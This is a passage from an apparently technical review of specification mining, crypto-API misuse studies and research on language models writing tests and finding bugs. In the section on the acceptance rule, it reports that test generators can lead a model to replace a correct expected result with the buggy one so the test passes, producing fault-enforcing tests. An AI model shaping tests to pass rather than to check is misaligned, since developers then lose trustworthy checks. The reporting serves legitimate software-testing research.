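Later studies found similar or higher rates. *CRYLOGGER* (2020) describes a tool that checks apps while they run. Its developers tested 1,780 popular Android apps, and Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* reports that every app broke at least one of 26 rules. Feichtner, in *A Comparative Study of Misapplied Crypto in Android and iOS*, cites problems in 82% of the iOS apps that researchers had checked. The newest studies count misuses instead of apps. Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, report 7,473 misuses in 328 security-critical projects. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) reports 12,975 in 507 apps for robots, drones and similar machines,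 with a disproportionate share in a small group of apps. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) reports the same kinds of mistake in code written by language models.

These figures don't show that most individual calls are wrong, because an app counts as faulty if even one of its calls is wrong. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Negative Results on Mining Crypto-API Usage Rules in Android Apps*, examined 598,875 releases of 39,213 apps and found at least one misuse in 96% of the releases, but only about 18 misuses per 100 uses. The two figures are compatible because the median release had 10 uses. If each use had an independent 18% chance of being wrong, about 86% of releases with 10 uses would contain an error.

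| Java interface | Misuses per use | Releases using it that misuse it at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *PBEKeySpec* (turns a password into a key) | 0.46 | 56% |
| *MessageDigest* (computes a short fingerprint of some data) | 0.29 | 93% |
| *Cipher* (encrypts and decrypts) | 0.27 | 51% |
| *SecureRandom* (generates unpredictable numbers) | 0.003 | 1% |

At least 71% of the uses of *MessageDigest* were correct, even though 93% of the releases that used it made a mistake somewhere. The 71% is a minimum because one use can contain several misuses. Gao and colleagues argue that taking the most common usage as the rule fails for Android cryptography because wrong usage is so widespread. Their counts support a weaker claim, since correct uses outnumber wrong ones for every interface they studied. But about 22% of *MessageDigest* uses specified an unsuitable fingerprint method, usually an outdated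 one, which is enough to give the rule "choose a strong method" a negative score. Some of those uses are harmless, for example when an app uses the fingerprint only to detect accidental damage to a file.

Certificate-checking code gives a clearer example of a wrong majority. Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025), in *From base cases to backdoors*, collected 21,682 certificate-checking methods from 20,508 Android apps, most of which control household devices or other connected hardware. Of these methods, 34.2% were empty, so they accepted any certificate. Another 1,632 checked whether the certificate had expired, and 62.5% of those checked nothing else, so they would accept an impostor's certificate as long as it was current. A simple majority vote among those 1,632 methods would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that checking the date is enough. The sample probably makes apps look worse than they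 are, because apps that let Android check certificates don't need to write such a method.

An error can be the most common version even if most programs don't make it. Empty methods are all alike, while programmers can write a working check in many ways, so a tool that looks for the most common version may pick the empty one. But 62.5% is well below 95%, so on this evidence a tool that requires 90% agreement is more likely to miss a security rule than to flag the programs that follow it.

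### Counting copies as separate votes

A thousand programs are strong evidence only if their programmers made separate decisions, and many programmers don't. *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* cites research showing that Android developers prefer informal sources such as the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow to official documentation, although the site promotes many insecure usages. If hundreds of programmers paste in the same faulty answer, its mistake is counted hundreds of times.

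In the certificate example, suppose every piece of connection code exists in ten copies. The 1,000 programs then represent 100 decisions, 95 of them wrong. The share of wrong decisions is still 95%, but the score of "connect without checking" falls from 5.3 to 1.7.

When many programs copy the same mistake, most programs can be wrong even if most independent decisions were right. Suppose 940 of the 950 faulty programs copied one tutorial, and the programmers of the other 60 programs worked independently, with 10 skipping the check and 50 including it. Counting the tutorial once leaves 61 decisions, of which 50 (82%) are correct.

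One decision can put the same mistake in many programs. Egele and colleagues found that in 5,656 of the 7,656 apps that used ECB, the programmer had named only an encryption method, such as AES, and the library had filled in ECB by default. Many of these programmers may never have thought about the mode, so their apps are mostly evidence of what the library's designers chose. Similarly, 36% of the apps included AdMob, Google's advertising library, which encrypted the phone's location with a fixed key.

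Olaiya and Nadkarni found 858 instances of code that contains the name of a secure mode, GCM, but moves the G back two letters in the alphabet and the M back eleven, which gives ECB. They interpret this as an attempt to deceive reviewers and checking tools. The repetition is more likely to come from shared or copied code than from hundreds of programmers inventing the trick independently. A tool that only searched the text for "GCM" would count all 858 as correct.

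Mining tools can fail to distinguish copies from independent uses. In one experiment in *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, researchers gave each of four tools 50 copies of one correct example so that it would learn how to use an interface, and made sure that it counted the copies separately. The tools would have learned an incorrect use just as well from 50 copies of a faulty example.

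Removing duplicates would help, but programmers can also make the same mistake independently because the same thing misled them. Some encryption modes need a fresh random starting value for each message, and Egele and colleagues found that the documentation did not warn against using a constant. They also followed one password manager through two years of changes, during which the developer was clearly trying to get the encryption right. The program began with ECB, then switched to a better mode with a constant starting value, then generated the value with an ordinary random number generator instead of a secure one.

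### False alarms in real projects

Outside cryptography, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues tested mined rules on ordinary Java programs in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs during Runtime*. They ran the tests of 200 open-source projects while a monitoring tool checked for broken rules. They used 182 rules that other researchers had written by hand from Java's documentation and 17 that a tool had mined from traces. They then inspected a selection of the violations and reported the apparent bugs to each project's developers.

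| | Handwritten rules | Mined rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| Undecided | 12 | 10 |
| False-alarm rate, leaving out undecided cases | 82.8% | 97.9% |
| Rules that led to a real bug | 11 | 3 |

The mined rules performed badly even after careful selection. Legunsen and colleagues started with 223 rules and discarded 206, mainly because they were too large to understand, concerned libraries that few of the projects used, or required an order between unrelated calls. The remaining 17 exposed four bugs, three of which the handwritten rules had already found.

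Copying also inflated the count of real bugs. Forty of the 110 came from one project, *joda-time*, where 33 tests repeated similar code. Legunsen and colleagues say they would have counted only four bugs there if that code had been in one shared method. Three years later, they repeated the experiment with 161 of the handwritten rules on 18 larger projects and again found that about 86% of the violations were false alarms.

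Nobody derived the handwritten rules by counting, so a wrong majority can't explain their alarms. Many left out legitimate alternatives. One requires a program to call *hasNext* before fetching an item from a list, but a program that has just checked that the list isn't empty can safely fetch the first item without it. Of 154 violations of this rule, 150 were false alarms. Other rules flagged harmless habits, such as closing a file twice.

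### Rare usage and missing examples

*A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* traces the errors of mining tools to their causes. The study ran four tools on five projects and reviewed up to 20 of each tool's highest-ranked reports per project. Only 17 of the 230 reports were correct. The share of correct reports ranged from 0% to 11.4% across the tools.

Of the false alarms, 34.3% concerned usage that was rare but legitimate. For example, programs often read both the key and the value of a table entry, so two of the tools reported code that needed only one. Another 19.2% concerned a different correct way of doing the same job, and 23.9% arose because a tool had misread the code. The researchers list seven causes, and none is a mistake by the majority. For everyday interfaces such as lists and tables, the usual way seems to be correct, and the tools go wrong by treating it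 as the only correct way.

The tools also missed most of the misuses. Their recall, the share of known misuses they found, ranged from 0% to 20.8%. Even these figures are inflated, because the tools themselves had discovered 14 of the 53 known misuses in the first experiment. Of the other 39, the four tools together found two. When the researchers supplied the 50 copies of a correct example, recall on a slightly different set of misuses rose to between 20.3% and 48.4%. The researchers therefore blame a shortage of correct examples within single projects. A project that uses a function only once, and wrongly, contains no correct example of its use.

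*Investigating next steps in static API misuse detection* (2019) describes MUDetect, a tool that mines many projects at once. Developers accepted three of the fixes its creators proposed. The additional examples from mining more projects could help with a function that each project uses only once or twice, and might reveal that a rare usage is legitimate. They would not help with a mistake that most projects share, such as the certificate checks that look only at the date, because the larger sample would contain the mistake in about the same proportion.

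### Leaving the judgement to a person

Engler and colleagues would reply that their tools only rank possible errors for a person to judge, so false alarms matter little if the real bugs come first.

Legunsen and colleagues' results do not completely rule out this reply. They randomly sampled the mined rules' violations, so they did not test whether a good ranking would have put the four real bugs near the top. Developers also accepted 76 of the 95 bugs the researchers reported from both kinds of rule, although one who accepted a fix doubted that it was necessary.

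But the work is slow. Each reviewer spent between 4 and 54 minutes on a violation. At those speeds, finding one real bug would take between 23 minutes and about 5 hours with the handwritten rules, and between 3 and 43 hours with the mined ones. That much time might be reasonable for a serious security hole, but not for a missing check that has never caused a failure. The whole process, including writing and discussing the fixes, took about 1,200 hours. *Active Learning of Discriminative Subgraph Patterns for API Misuse Detection* (2022) cites studies showing that developers rarely use tools with many false alarms.

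The evaluation of the four misuse detectors tests the reply more directly, because its reviewers read only each tool's highest-ranked reports. For every tool, at least 88% of those reports were still wrong. The two previously known misuses that the tools found were ranked 309th and 613th, so hardly anyone would have reached them. Engler and colleagues did much better with paired calls in Linux, but they knew operating systems well.

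An expert could use a wrong majority to find bugs. If a tool flagged one of the 50 correct programs for checking certificates, someone who understood certificates would see that the program was right and examine the other 950. Engler and colleagues found one of their worst Linux bugs in a similar way. This works only if the person reading the tool's report already knows the rule, and Gao and colleagues' data suggest that many app developers do not.

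Gao and colleagues hoped to learn the rules for using cryptography from updates, assuming that developers gradually correct their mistakes. But more than 95% of the misuses they tracked went through an update unchanged. Of the 162,970 changes that affected a misuse, 47% fixed one, 44% introduced one and 9% replaced one with another. Popular, highly rated finance apps did no better. About a quarter of the introduced misuses were ones that an earlier update had removed, which suggests that the developers had not known they were fixing anything.

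## Do language models recover the intent or copy the bug?

A language model can use names and comments, which Daikon ignores. If the shop's programmer had called the constant 50 *free_shipping_minimum* instead of *limit*, a model could infer that an order of exactly 50 should qualify. The model was probably also trained on the checkout code of many other shops.

But the model also reads the faulty comparison. Language models write each piece of text based on all the text before it, so a bug in the code can influence the test that follows. Code is also right much more often than it is wrong, so "total > 50" is usually a good guide to what the programmer wanted. When the name and the comparison disagree, the model has to give more weight to one of them.

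### Judging an assertion beside faulty code

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, measured how much faulty code changes a model's judgement. They took tests from 24 Java projects and asked models whether each test's assertion was correct. They treated the original code as correct, and made faulty versions of it with small changes. They also collected wrong assertions, which fail on the original code. The table shows how often DeepSeek V3 gave the right answer when its prompt included the function, its documentation and the surrounding class:

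| | Correct assertion | Wrong assertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct code | 55% | 81% |
| Faulty code | 39% | 96% |

In the "correct assertion" column, only the code differs between the rows. This is like asking the model to judge "an order of 50 ships free" first beside the corrected checkout code and then beside the faulty code. The bug reduced acceptance of the correct assertion by 16 percentage points. With the same prompt, acceptance fell by 7 to 14 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Codestral.

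The drop is more informative than the 39% itself, because DeepSeek V3 rejected 45% of correct assertions even when the code was right. When the researchers asked why, the answer was often that the assertion was true but too vague to be a useful test.

The 96% doesn't show that a model would reject an assertion that encodes the bug, such as "an order of 50 pays 5". An assertion counted as wrong if it was false for the original code, whether or not it matched the bug. "An order of 50 pays 7" would count, and it is easy to reject because neither version of the code charges 7.

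All four models are now old, but Konstantinou and colleagues have since revised the paper and added GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers. With the fullest prompt, it accepted 92% of correct assertions when the code was correct and 65% when it was faulty. It did better than DeepSeek V3 in both cases, but its drop was larger, possibly because a model that follows what code does more accurately is more likely to detect that the code contradicts an assertion, and then to reject the assertion. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy made little difference.

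The researchers also tested whether names help the models. They took 1,000 tests that developers had written and replaced test names such as *shouldThrowForExistingPath* with *test0*, and variable names such as *path* with *var0*. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1% with the fullest prompt, and Codestral's from 88.6% to 84.9%. Renaming does not change what a test does, so the models had been relying partly on the names. This is a problem for tools that use EvoSuite to write the steps of a test and a model to write the assertion, because EvoSuite's names are mostly meaningless.

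### Writing tests after the code

Programmers increasingly ask one model to write some code and then to write tests for it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied what happens when that code is wrong. They had five models attempt short Python tasks ten times each. For each task, they kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest reference tests, excluding solutions that crashed or failed more than half the tests. They counted a fault as detected if a generated test failed on the faulty solution and passed on the correct one.

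Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests that it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone. Every model's tests detected fewer faults when written after the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

The models also received both the description and the faulty code in a new conversation. On average, their fault detection rate was 13.2 points lower than with the description alone, and only 1.9 points higher than with the code alone. They mostly followed the code even though they had a description of the intended behaviour. Asking them to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests did not raise detection to the level reached with the description alone.

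The gap seems to come from the tests' expected results rather than their inputs. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults, meaning that fewer of them used an input on which the faulty program gives a wrong answer, but they detected more faults overall. In the shop example, any test with an order of 50 triggers the bug, but it detects the bug only if its expected result is free shipping.

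Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found a much wider gap between triggering faults and detecting them. They collected 6,066 faults in code written by models, choosing ones that few tests trigger. Generated tests triggered about a third of these faults and detected only 1% to 2%. Having a model write the assertions without seeing the code helped, but most faults still went undetected.

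Checking that the tests run every line is therefore not enough. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, tried 11 models on 318 Java methods with real bugs. When the models had read the corrected code, the amount of code their tests ran gave some indication of how well those tests would catch bugs, but it was not a reliable sign when the models had read the buggy code.

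The models in the coding-before-testing study missed three quarters of the faults even when they weren't shown the code, partly because the researchers had chosen hard faults. A model may also misread an unclear description the same way when it writes the code and when it writes the tests. The tasks were short exercises, each with a written description, and none of the five models was among the strongest available in 2026.

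### Tests that enforce the fault

A test that misses a bug does no direct harm, but a fault-enforcing test makes the bug harder to fix. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis counted such tests in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They used 145 pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers propose to add to a project. These came from three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). The experiment had four steps:

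1. The researchers treated the code after each pull request as correct. They then made 60,780 faulty versions in total with small changes, such as replacing one comparison with another, in or near the functions that the pull request had changed.
2. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could detect when it had both versions.
3. For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed on the faulty code.
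4. The researchers ran the test on the faulty and the correct code and put it in one of four classes.

| Class of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

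There were between 3.5 and 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so the function raised an error whenever someone called it with its default settings. The generated test passes only if the function raises that error. A programmer would probably have suspected a bug, because few people design a function to fail with its default settings.

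These percentages apply only to code with a known fault that the existing tests miss. The share of fault-enforcing tests among all generated tests would be lower, because much of the code programmers submit has no such fault.

Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests, putting the same fault into each later version of the code. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still accepted their fault, depending on the project. Nearly all the others left the experiment because programmers had rewritten the faulty lines, and only seven tests began to detect the fault. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. In a separate simulation, the researchers added faults one after another until some versions contained more than 20, and the tests still enforced 83% to 92%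 of the faults at the end.

Months of real changes to the surrounding code rarely exposed the faults. This is more useful to know than that unedited tests kept expecting the same results, which is unsurprising. But the simulation had no users to complain about wrong results and no programmers to review the generated tests, so it doesn't show how long such bugs would last in practice.

### What the acceptance rule adds

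Some of the fault-enforcing tests may not reflect the purpose the model inferred for the code. Test generators usually accept a test only if it passes on the current code. This can make a model replace a correct expected result with the buggy one, as can the pipeline that checks specifications against the code. If a model infers from the name *free_shipping_minimum* that an order of 50 ships free, its test will fail until the model changes the expected fee from 0 to 5.

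Under this rule, a tool can never accept a fault-revealing test. Charoosaei and colleagues could count such tests only because they kept the ones that still failed after six turns, which an ordinary tool would discard. Of the remaining tests, between 11% and 29% were fault-enforcing. The experiment doesn't show how many of these started out with the right expectation, and the researchers suggest repeating it without the rule.

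Another limitation is that the injected faults were small mechanical changes, whereas real bugs often come from a misunderstanding that affects several lines. The researchers found that many of the fault-revealing tests had caught obvious and unrealistic faults, so models might detect even fewer real ones. They also used only one fairly small model. They think a stronger model might more faithfully follow the instruction to make tests pass, and so enforce more faults, but they have not tested this.

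An experiment with real bugs and no acceptance rule gave much better results. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) took 36 bugs from Java projects and the tests developers had written to expose them. They removed the assertions and asked two older models to write new ones, without telling them that the code had a bug. The new assertions failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one in 54% of cases when the models were given the whole buggy class, and in 40% when they were given only the buggy function.

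These models had an easier task because the test already contained an input that triggers the bug, as well as evidence of what the developer wanted. In one case, a comment describes a function as making a "deep", or independent, copy of an object, but the copy still shares data with the original. The developer's test copies an object and then adds something to the original. A reader can guess from those steps that the next line should check that the copy has not changed.

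Without any of the program's code, the models' assertions succeeded in 41% of cases, slightly more often than with the buggy function. Many of the failed assertions did not compile. Among all the assertions that compiled, about 83% distinguished the two versions when the model had no code, and about 70% when it had the whole buggy class. Seeing the class helped the models write valid Java, but it may have led some of them to copy the bug. The comparison is rough, because the assertions that compiled without the class may come from easier cases.

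### Agents that find bugs from inferred properties

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used a model to look for bugs directly. In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates many inputs to find one that violates it. The researchers had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 choose the properties for 100 Python packages. They told it to test only properties supported by the documentation, the comments or the way other code used a function. When a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the code or the property was wrong.

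The agent wrote 984 bug reports for about $5.56 each. The researchers used a model to score the reports, then reviewed a random 50 from the top-scoring 80%. They judged that 56% of these described real bugs, and that 32% described real bugs worth reporting to the developers. After improving the scoring method, they reviewed the 21 reports with full marks and judged that 18 described real bugs.

One of the bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers, sometimes returned negative ones because of rounding. In another package, a function that should split a collection into chunks returned the first chunk every time. The developers of both packages accepted fixes. The agent used prior knowledge of Wald distributions and of chunking to infer these properties, rather than learning them from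 the program's output. Daikon would have deleted "the result is positive" at the first negative number, but the agent reported the number as a bug.

The same background knowledge also led the agent to report intended behaviour as bugs. It reported that a function for finding the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was deliberate, because one option gives the date in the older Julian calendar, but agreed it was confusing. In another package, the agent tested whether an object called *LookupDict* behaved like an ordinary Python dictionary, as its name and code suggest. It does not, and the package's maintainer had already told another user that it was never meant to.

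People can find these judgements hard too. Two of the researchers scored the 50 reports separately, and their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences by discussion, so the 56% is mostly the researchers' view of what the developers intended. Maaz and colleagues sent only five of the bugs to the developers. Four were accepted as real or had a fix waiting for review, and the fifth was the Easter report.

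### An inferred bound that was too low

*Code-Augur*, by Zhengxiong Luo and colleagues, uses a fuzzer to test the assumptions behind an agent's judgement that a piece of code is secure. When an input breaks an assumption, the agent decides whether the program has a security hole or the assumption was wrong. Code-Augur found 22 new security holes in widely used open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. On two sets of test programs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, 45 of its 117 finds came from broken assumptions, 54 from the agent reading the code, and 18 from ordinary fuzzing.

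One case involved gpsd, a program that collects data from GPS receivers. It stores details of the visible satellites in an array with 184 entries, and the agent inferred that the satellite count never exceeds 184. But more than ten parts of the program copied the count from incoming data without checking it. A malicious message could set the count to 256, and other parts of the program would then read past the end of the array.

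Luo and colleagues compared the inferred rule with four months of fixes by gpsd's developers. The first fix limited the satellite count in only one of the places that read the array, so the program could still store a count that broke the rule. The developers then added limits where the program receives the data. Later, another input broke the rule, but its count was legitimate because one make of receiver can report up to 230 satellites. The developers enlarged the array to 230 entries.

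The inferred rule was partly right. The number of satellites must not exceed the size of the array, but the size the programmers had chosen, 184, was too small. If the developers had treated the rule as a specification, the program would have rejected or truncated valid data. Finding the mistake required a fact about receivers that was not in the rule or in the array's declaration.

Reading past the end of an array is an error whatever the program is for, so the agent could recognise this bug without knowing much about what gpsd's developers wanted. Many of the other security holes were of this kind. By contrast, a charge of 5 on an order of 50 doesn't crash anything and is an ordinary result.

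### How both sets of results can be right

The shop example shows how a model can copy bugs into tests and also be good at finding them. The observer expects one program in a hundred to get the comparison at 50 wrong, so after seeing the code charge 5, the observer puts the odds that the shop intended the charge at 99 to one. Suppose a comment in the code reads "free shipping from 50", and comments like this state the right policy 95% of the time, whether or not the code is correct. The comment is 19 times as likely if the shop intends free shipping at 50 as if it intends the charge (95% against 5%). The odds in favour of the charge therefore fall to 99/19, or about five to one.

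If a model has to write a single expected fee, 5 is still the better guess, because the comment is wrong in about five such programs out of six. In the sixth, the model has written a fault-enforcing test. But an agent that reports the disagreement would find a real bug in about one report out of six, compared with one program in a hundred if it picked programs at random. The agent can rely on the same evidence as the test writer, because a report can be useful even when it is probably wrong.

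More evidence could change the best guess. If someone else had independently written another comment with the same promise, the odds would be about 3.6 to one in favour of free shipping. If one programmer had written both comments after misreading the policy, the second would add almost no evidence.

The studies also measure different things. The experiments with faulty code count how many known faults the tests miss, while Maaz and colleagues count how many bug reports are correct. An agent could produce hundreds of correct reports across 100 packages and still miss most of their bugs, and nobody knows how many bugs those packages contain. None of these studies compares the two approaches with the same model and the same bugs, so the stronger model in Maaz and colleagues' experiment may explain part of the difference.

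An agent that looks for disagreements also needs something in the code, the documentation or the agent's background knowledge that conflicts with the bug. In the shop's original checkout code, the 50 is just named *limit*, and no comment mentions shipping. Free shipping above 50 is a common enough policy, so an agent reading this code would find no conflict to report.

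## What outside information separates a requirement from a habit?

An agent that reads only the shop's original checkout code has no reason to doubt the charge of 5 on an order of 50. To find the bug, it needs information that the code's behaviour doesn't contain. Researchers have tried measures of code quality, experiments on the program, written requirements and questions to people.

### Giving better code more weight

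Engler and colleagues' ranking counts every place in the code equally. Le Goues and Weimer think this is a mistake, because a rarely used function that an inexperienced programmer copied and edited last week is a poor guide to correct use. Code that breaks a real requirement contains a bug, so it should tend to have lower quality than code that follows the requirement. If the rule is only a habit, code that breaks it and code that follows it should not differ in quality.

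They illustrate this with the two pairs of calls from Ptolemy II that frequency could not separate: the required pair *getReadAccess* and *doneReading*, and the merely habitual pair *isConstant* and *isEvaluated*. The table compares paths through the code that follow each rule with paths that break it:

| | Requirement: follows | Requirement: breaks | Habit: follows | Habit: breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
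| Estimated chance that the path runs when its function is called | 39% | 4% | 31% | 58% |
| Highest readability score, from 0 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Average revision of last change, out of 29,324 | 15,387 | 20,884 | 25,189 | 19,238 |

Paths that follow the requirement run more often, are easier to read and have gone longer without changes than paths that break it. All three differences are reversed for the habit.

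Le Goues and Weimer's miner uses seven measures of code quality, including how much of the project the code's last author wrote and whether someone copied the code from elsewhere. It combines these with simple counts and with Weimer and Necula's clues about error handling. Le Goues and Weimer weighted each clue by fitting a formula to rules that people had already judged real or false. The most informative quality measure was how recently and how often the code had changed.

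On 12 Java programs with over 1.5 million lines of code, 63% of the miner's rules were false, compared with 89% for Weimer and Necula's. Its real rules exposed 884 violations, compared with 663 for theirs. On a stricter setting, only one of its rules (3%) was false, but it found about a third as many real rules as Weimer and Necula's miner.

A separate experiment shows that path quality matters even for a miner that doesn't measure it. When Le Goues and Weimer gave Weimer and Necula's miner only the best 45% of paths, it found all 86 real rules it had found with the full set. With a random 45% it found 58, and with the worst quarter it found two.

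The strict setting produced one false rule, that every database transaction must be committed, when it can also be cancelled. Nearly every path that didn't commit also didn't cancel, so it contained a real bug, and the low quality of those paths counted in favour of the false rule as well as the real one, that a transaction must be either committed or cancelled.

Quality weighting works if programmers make their mistakes mainly in poor code. The shop's bug could easily be in good code, since the checkout function is short, runs on every order and may not have changed for years. The observer in the earlier example expected one program in a hundred to get the comparison wrong, and so put the odds at 99 to one that the shop intended the charge. If the code's quality lowers that estimate to one in a thousand, the odds rise to 999 to one. The change is reasonable, but it makes the observer more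 confident of the wrong answer. Quality is evidence of how likely a mistake is, but the observer still has no evidence of what the shop wants.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

The tool that Gabel and Su built to break mined rules on purpose works on rules about the order of two calls. It stores the first call together with its inputs, then runs it just late enough to violate the rule, so that as little else as possible changes. They give four examples, two of which came up earlier:

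| Mined rule | Result of breaking it | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call *reset* before *execute* | The program crashes immediately | Required |
| Set one property of a file before another | The tests pass | Coincidence |
| Call *loadThis* before *invokeConstructor* when generating Java bytecode | Nothing crashes at first, but later tests fail because the bytecode is invalid | Required |
| Call *restoreMarkers* before *restoreSyncInfo* | The tests pass | Coincidence |

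The last two are hard to judge by reading the code. *loadThis* seems safe to move, because the object that contains it raises no error. The tests pass with the two *restore* functions in either order, although their many overlapping effects make the order look important.

Gabel and Su applied the tool to 7,848 rules mined from ten programs in DaCapo, a collection of widely used Java software. The experiments took two weeks of processor time.

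| Outcome | Rules | Tool's classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool could not break the rule | 963 | Probably not required |
| The program crashed before reaching the second call | 1,845 | Probably not required |
| The changed program finished and passed its tests | 4,303 | Probably not required |
| The program crashed during one of the two calls | 261 | Probably required |
| The changed program kept running but failed its tests | 476 | Probably required |

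Only 737 of the rules, about 9%, looked like requirements. Most of these did not cause a crash when the tool broke them. In Lucene, a search library, delaying a "commit" until after the index had closed corrupted the index in a way that a tool checking only for crashes would have missed.

The evidence against the 4,303 rules is fairly good, because for each rule there is a program that breaks it and still passes. Gabel and Su inspected 25 of the rules and found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%. At that rate, the tool would have wrongly rejected nearly 500 real requirements, a large number compared with the 737 it identified. The 1,845 early crashes are even weaker evidence. Some of these programs may crash because a programmer thought the rule important enough to write a check for it, yet the tool classifies the rule as probably not required.

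The method also assumes that the tests represent what people want. Users can supply their own tests, but by default the tool runs the original program, which Gabel and Su call "assumed-correct", on random inputs and records the outputs as correct.

A bug in the original program would mislead the tool. Suppose the shop also accepts vouchers. Its policy is to decide on free shipping before subtracting the voucher, but the code subtracts the voucher first. On an order of 60 with a voucher for 20, the code compares 40 with the limit and charges 5 for shipping, although the order should ship free. A miner infers the rule "subtract the voucher before choosing the fee". When Gabel and Su's tool reverses the two calls, the program gives the correct fee, 0. The recorded test expects 5, so it fails, and the tool classifies the buggy rule as a requirement. Gabel and Su considered cases like this, in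 which the program keeps running but fails its tests, the most interesting.

Tests can also lead the tool to reject a real requirement. If the shop did want to subtract vouchers first, but no test included a voucher, reversing the calls would change nothing that the tests check.

### Giving the tester the rules

A written requirement is more direct evidence of what somebody wanted. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much written requirements help a language model write tests. They wrote short requests for eight small functions and left out some of the rules. For example, a request to keep a number within a lower and an upper limit might omit what to do if the lower limit is above the upper one.

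Two Claude models each wrote three versions of every function. Of the 48 versions, 30 were faulty, typically because they accepted input that they should have rejected. One of these two models, Sonnet 4.6, then wrote the tests for all the versions without seeing the code. Only its instructions varied:

| What the tester received with the request | Faulty versions caught, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
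| Nothing else | 0 |
| An instruction to list the function's behaviours first | 2 |
| An instruction to test edge cases and invalid input | 18 |
| The full rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full rules, as a list with one test for each | 30 |

Without the rules, planning the tests made almost no difference. A reminder about edge cases helped considerably, but the tester then had to guess what should happen in those cases. In another experiment, on three trickier functions, this guessing caused false alarms in 33% of checks of correct code, compared with none when the tester had the rules. One function turns a number into a spreadsheet column name, such as 1 into A. The tester sensibly tried zero and assumed the function should report an error, but the reference version returned empty text.

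The researchers chose functions whose requests omitted something important, so the size of the effect applies to that kind of bug. On eight other tasks, where the difficulty was in the algorithm, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid attempts, so the tests had no bugs to catch. Haeri and Ghelichi also used functions from two widely used language-processing libraries, treating the real library's behavior as correct. Testers with rules caught 90% of the bugs in those functions, while testers with only the reminder about edge cases caught 40%.

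### Starting from the requirements or from the code

Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, used written requirements to test whole applications. Coding agents had built the 25 applications from detailed product descriptions, and they included imitations of Instagram, GitHub and Discord. The researchers compared two testing agents, both based on Claude Opus 5. One read the product description and wrote down rules before opening the code, though it could add more afterwards. The other received only the code and followed a version of Maaz and colleagues' method. A third agent, also based on Claude Opus 5, then reviewed the failing tests, without labels showing which agent wrote them, and merged those that exposed the same bug.

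The two agents found 169 candidate bugs. Both found 70 of them, the agent that started from the requirements found another 56, and the agent that started from the code found a different 43. The difference between their totals, 126 and 113, could easily be due to chance.

The two agents tended to find different kinds of bugs. Of the bugs that only the requirements agent found, 61% involved wrong results or records in a wrong state, and 16% involved mishandled input. For the bugs that only the code agent found, the figures were 31% and 49%.

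The requirements agent found a bug in the imitation of Instagram, where following a public account should take effect at once. If someone asked to follow a private account that later became public, the request stayed pending however often they tried again. The code raised no error, so an agent would need to know the product's rule to recognise the bug. The code agent noticed that some parts of an online shop checked for badly formed quantities and others crashed on them, which it could discover only by reading the code.

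A bug that both agents found shows what the requirement adds. In the chat application, a member with the right permission may remove another member of equal rank. The code that handled removals followed this rule, but the code that decided whether to show the "remove" button hid it when the ranks were equal. The code agent proposed changing the correct part to match the faulty one, which would have made the program consistent but wrong. Like Engler and colleagues' contradiction checkers, it could not tell which part was wrong. The product description showed which one was.

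Shukla and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, which bears on whether testers should work from the requirements alone. Each agent had to finalize its list of rules using only one source, and both agents could then read the code to write the tests.

| | Rules from requirements only | Rules from code only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests written | 704 | 502 |
| Share of tests that exposed a candidate bug | 14% | 31% |
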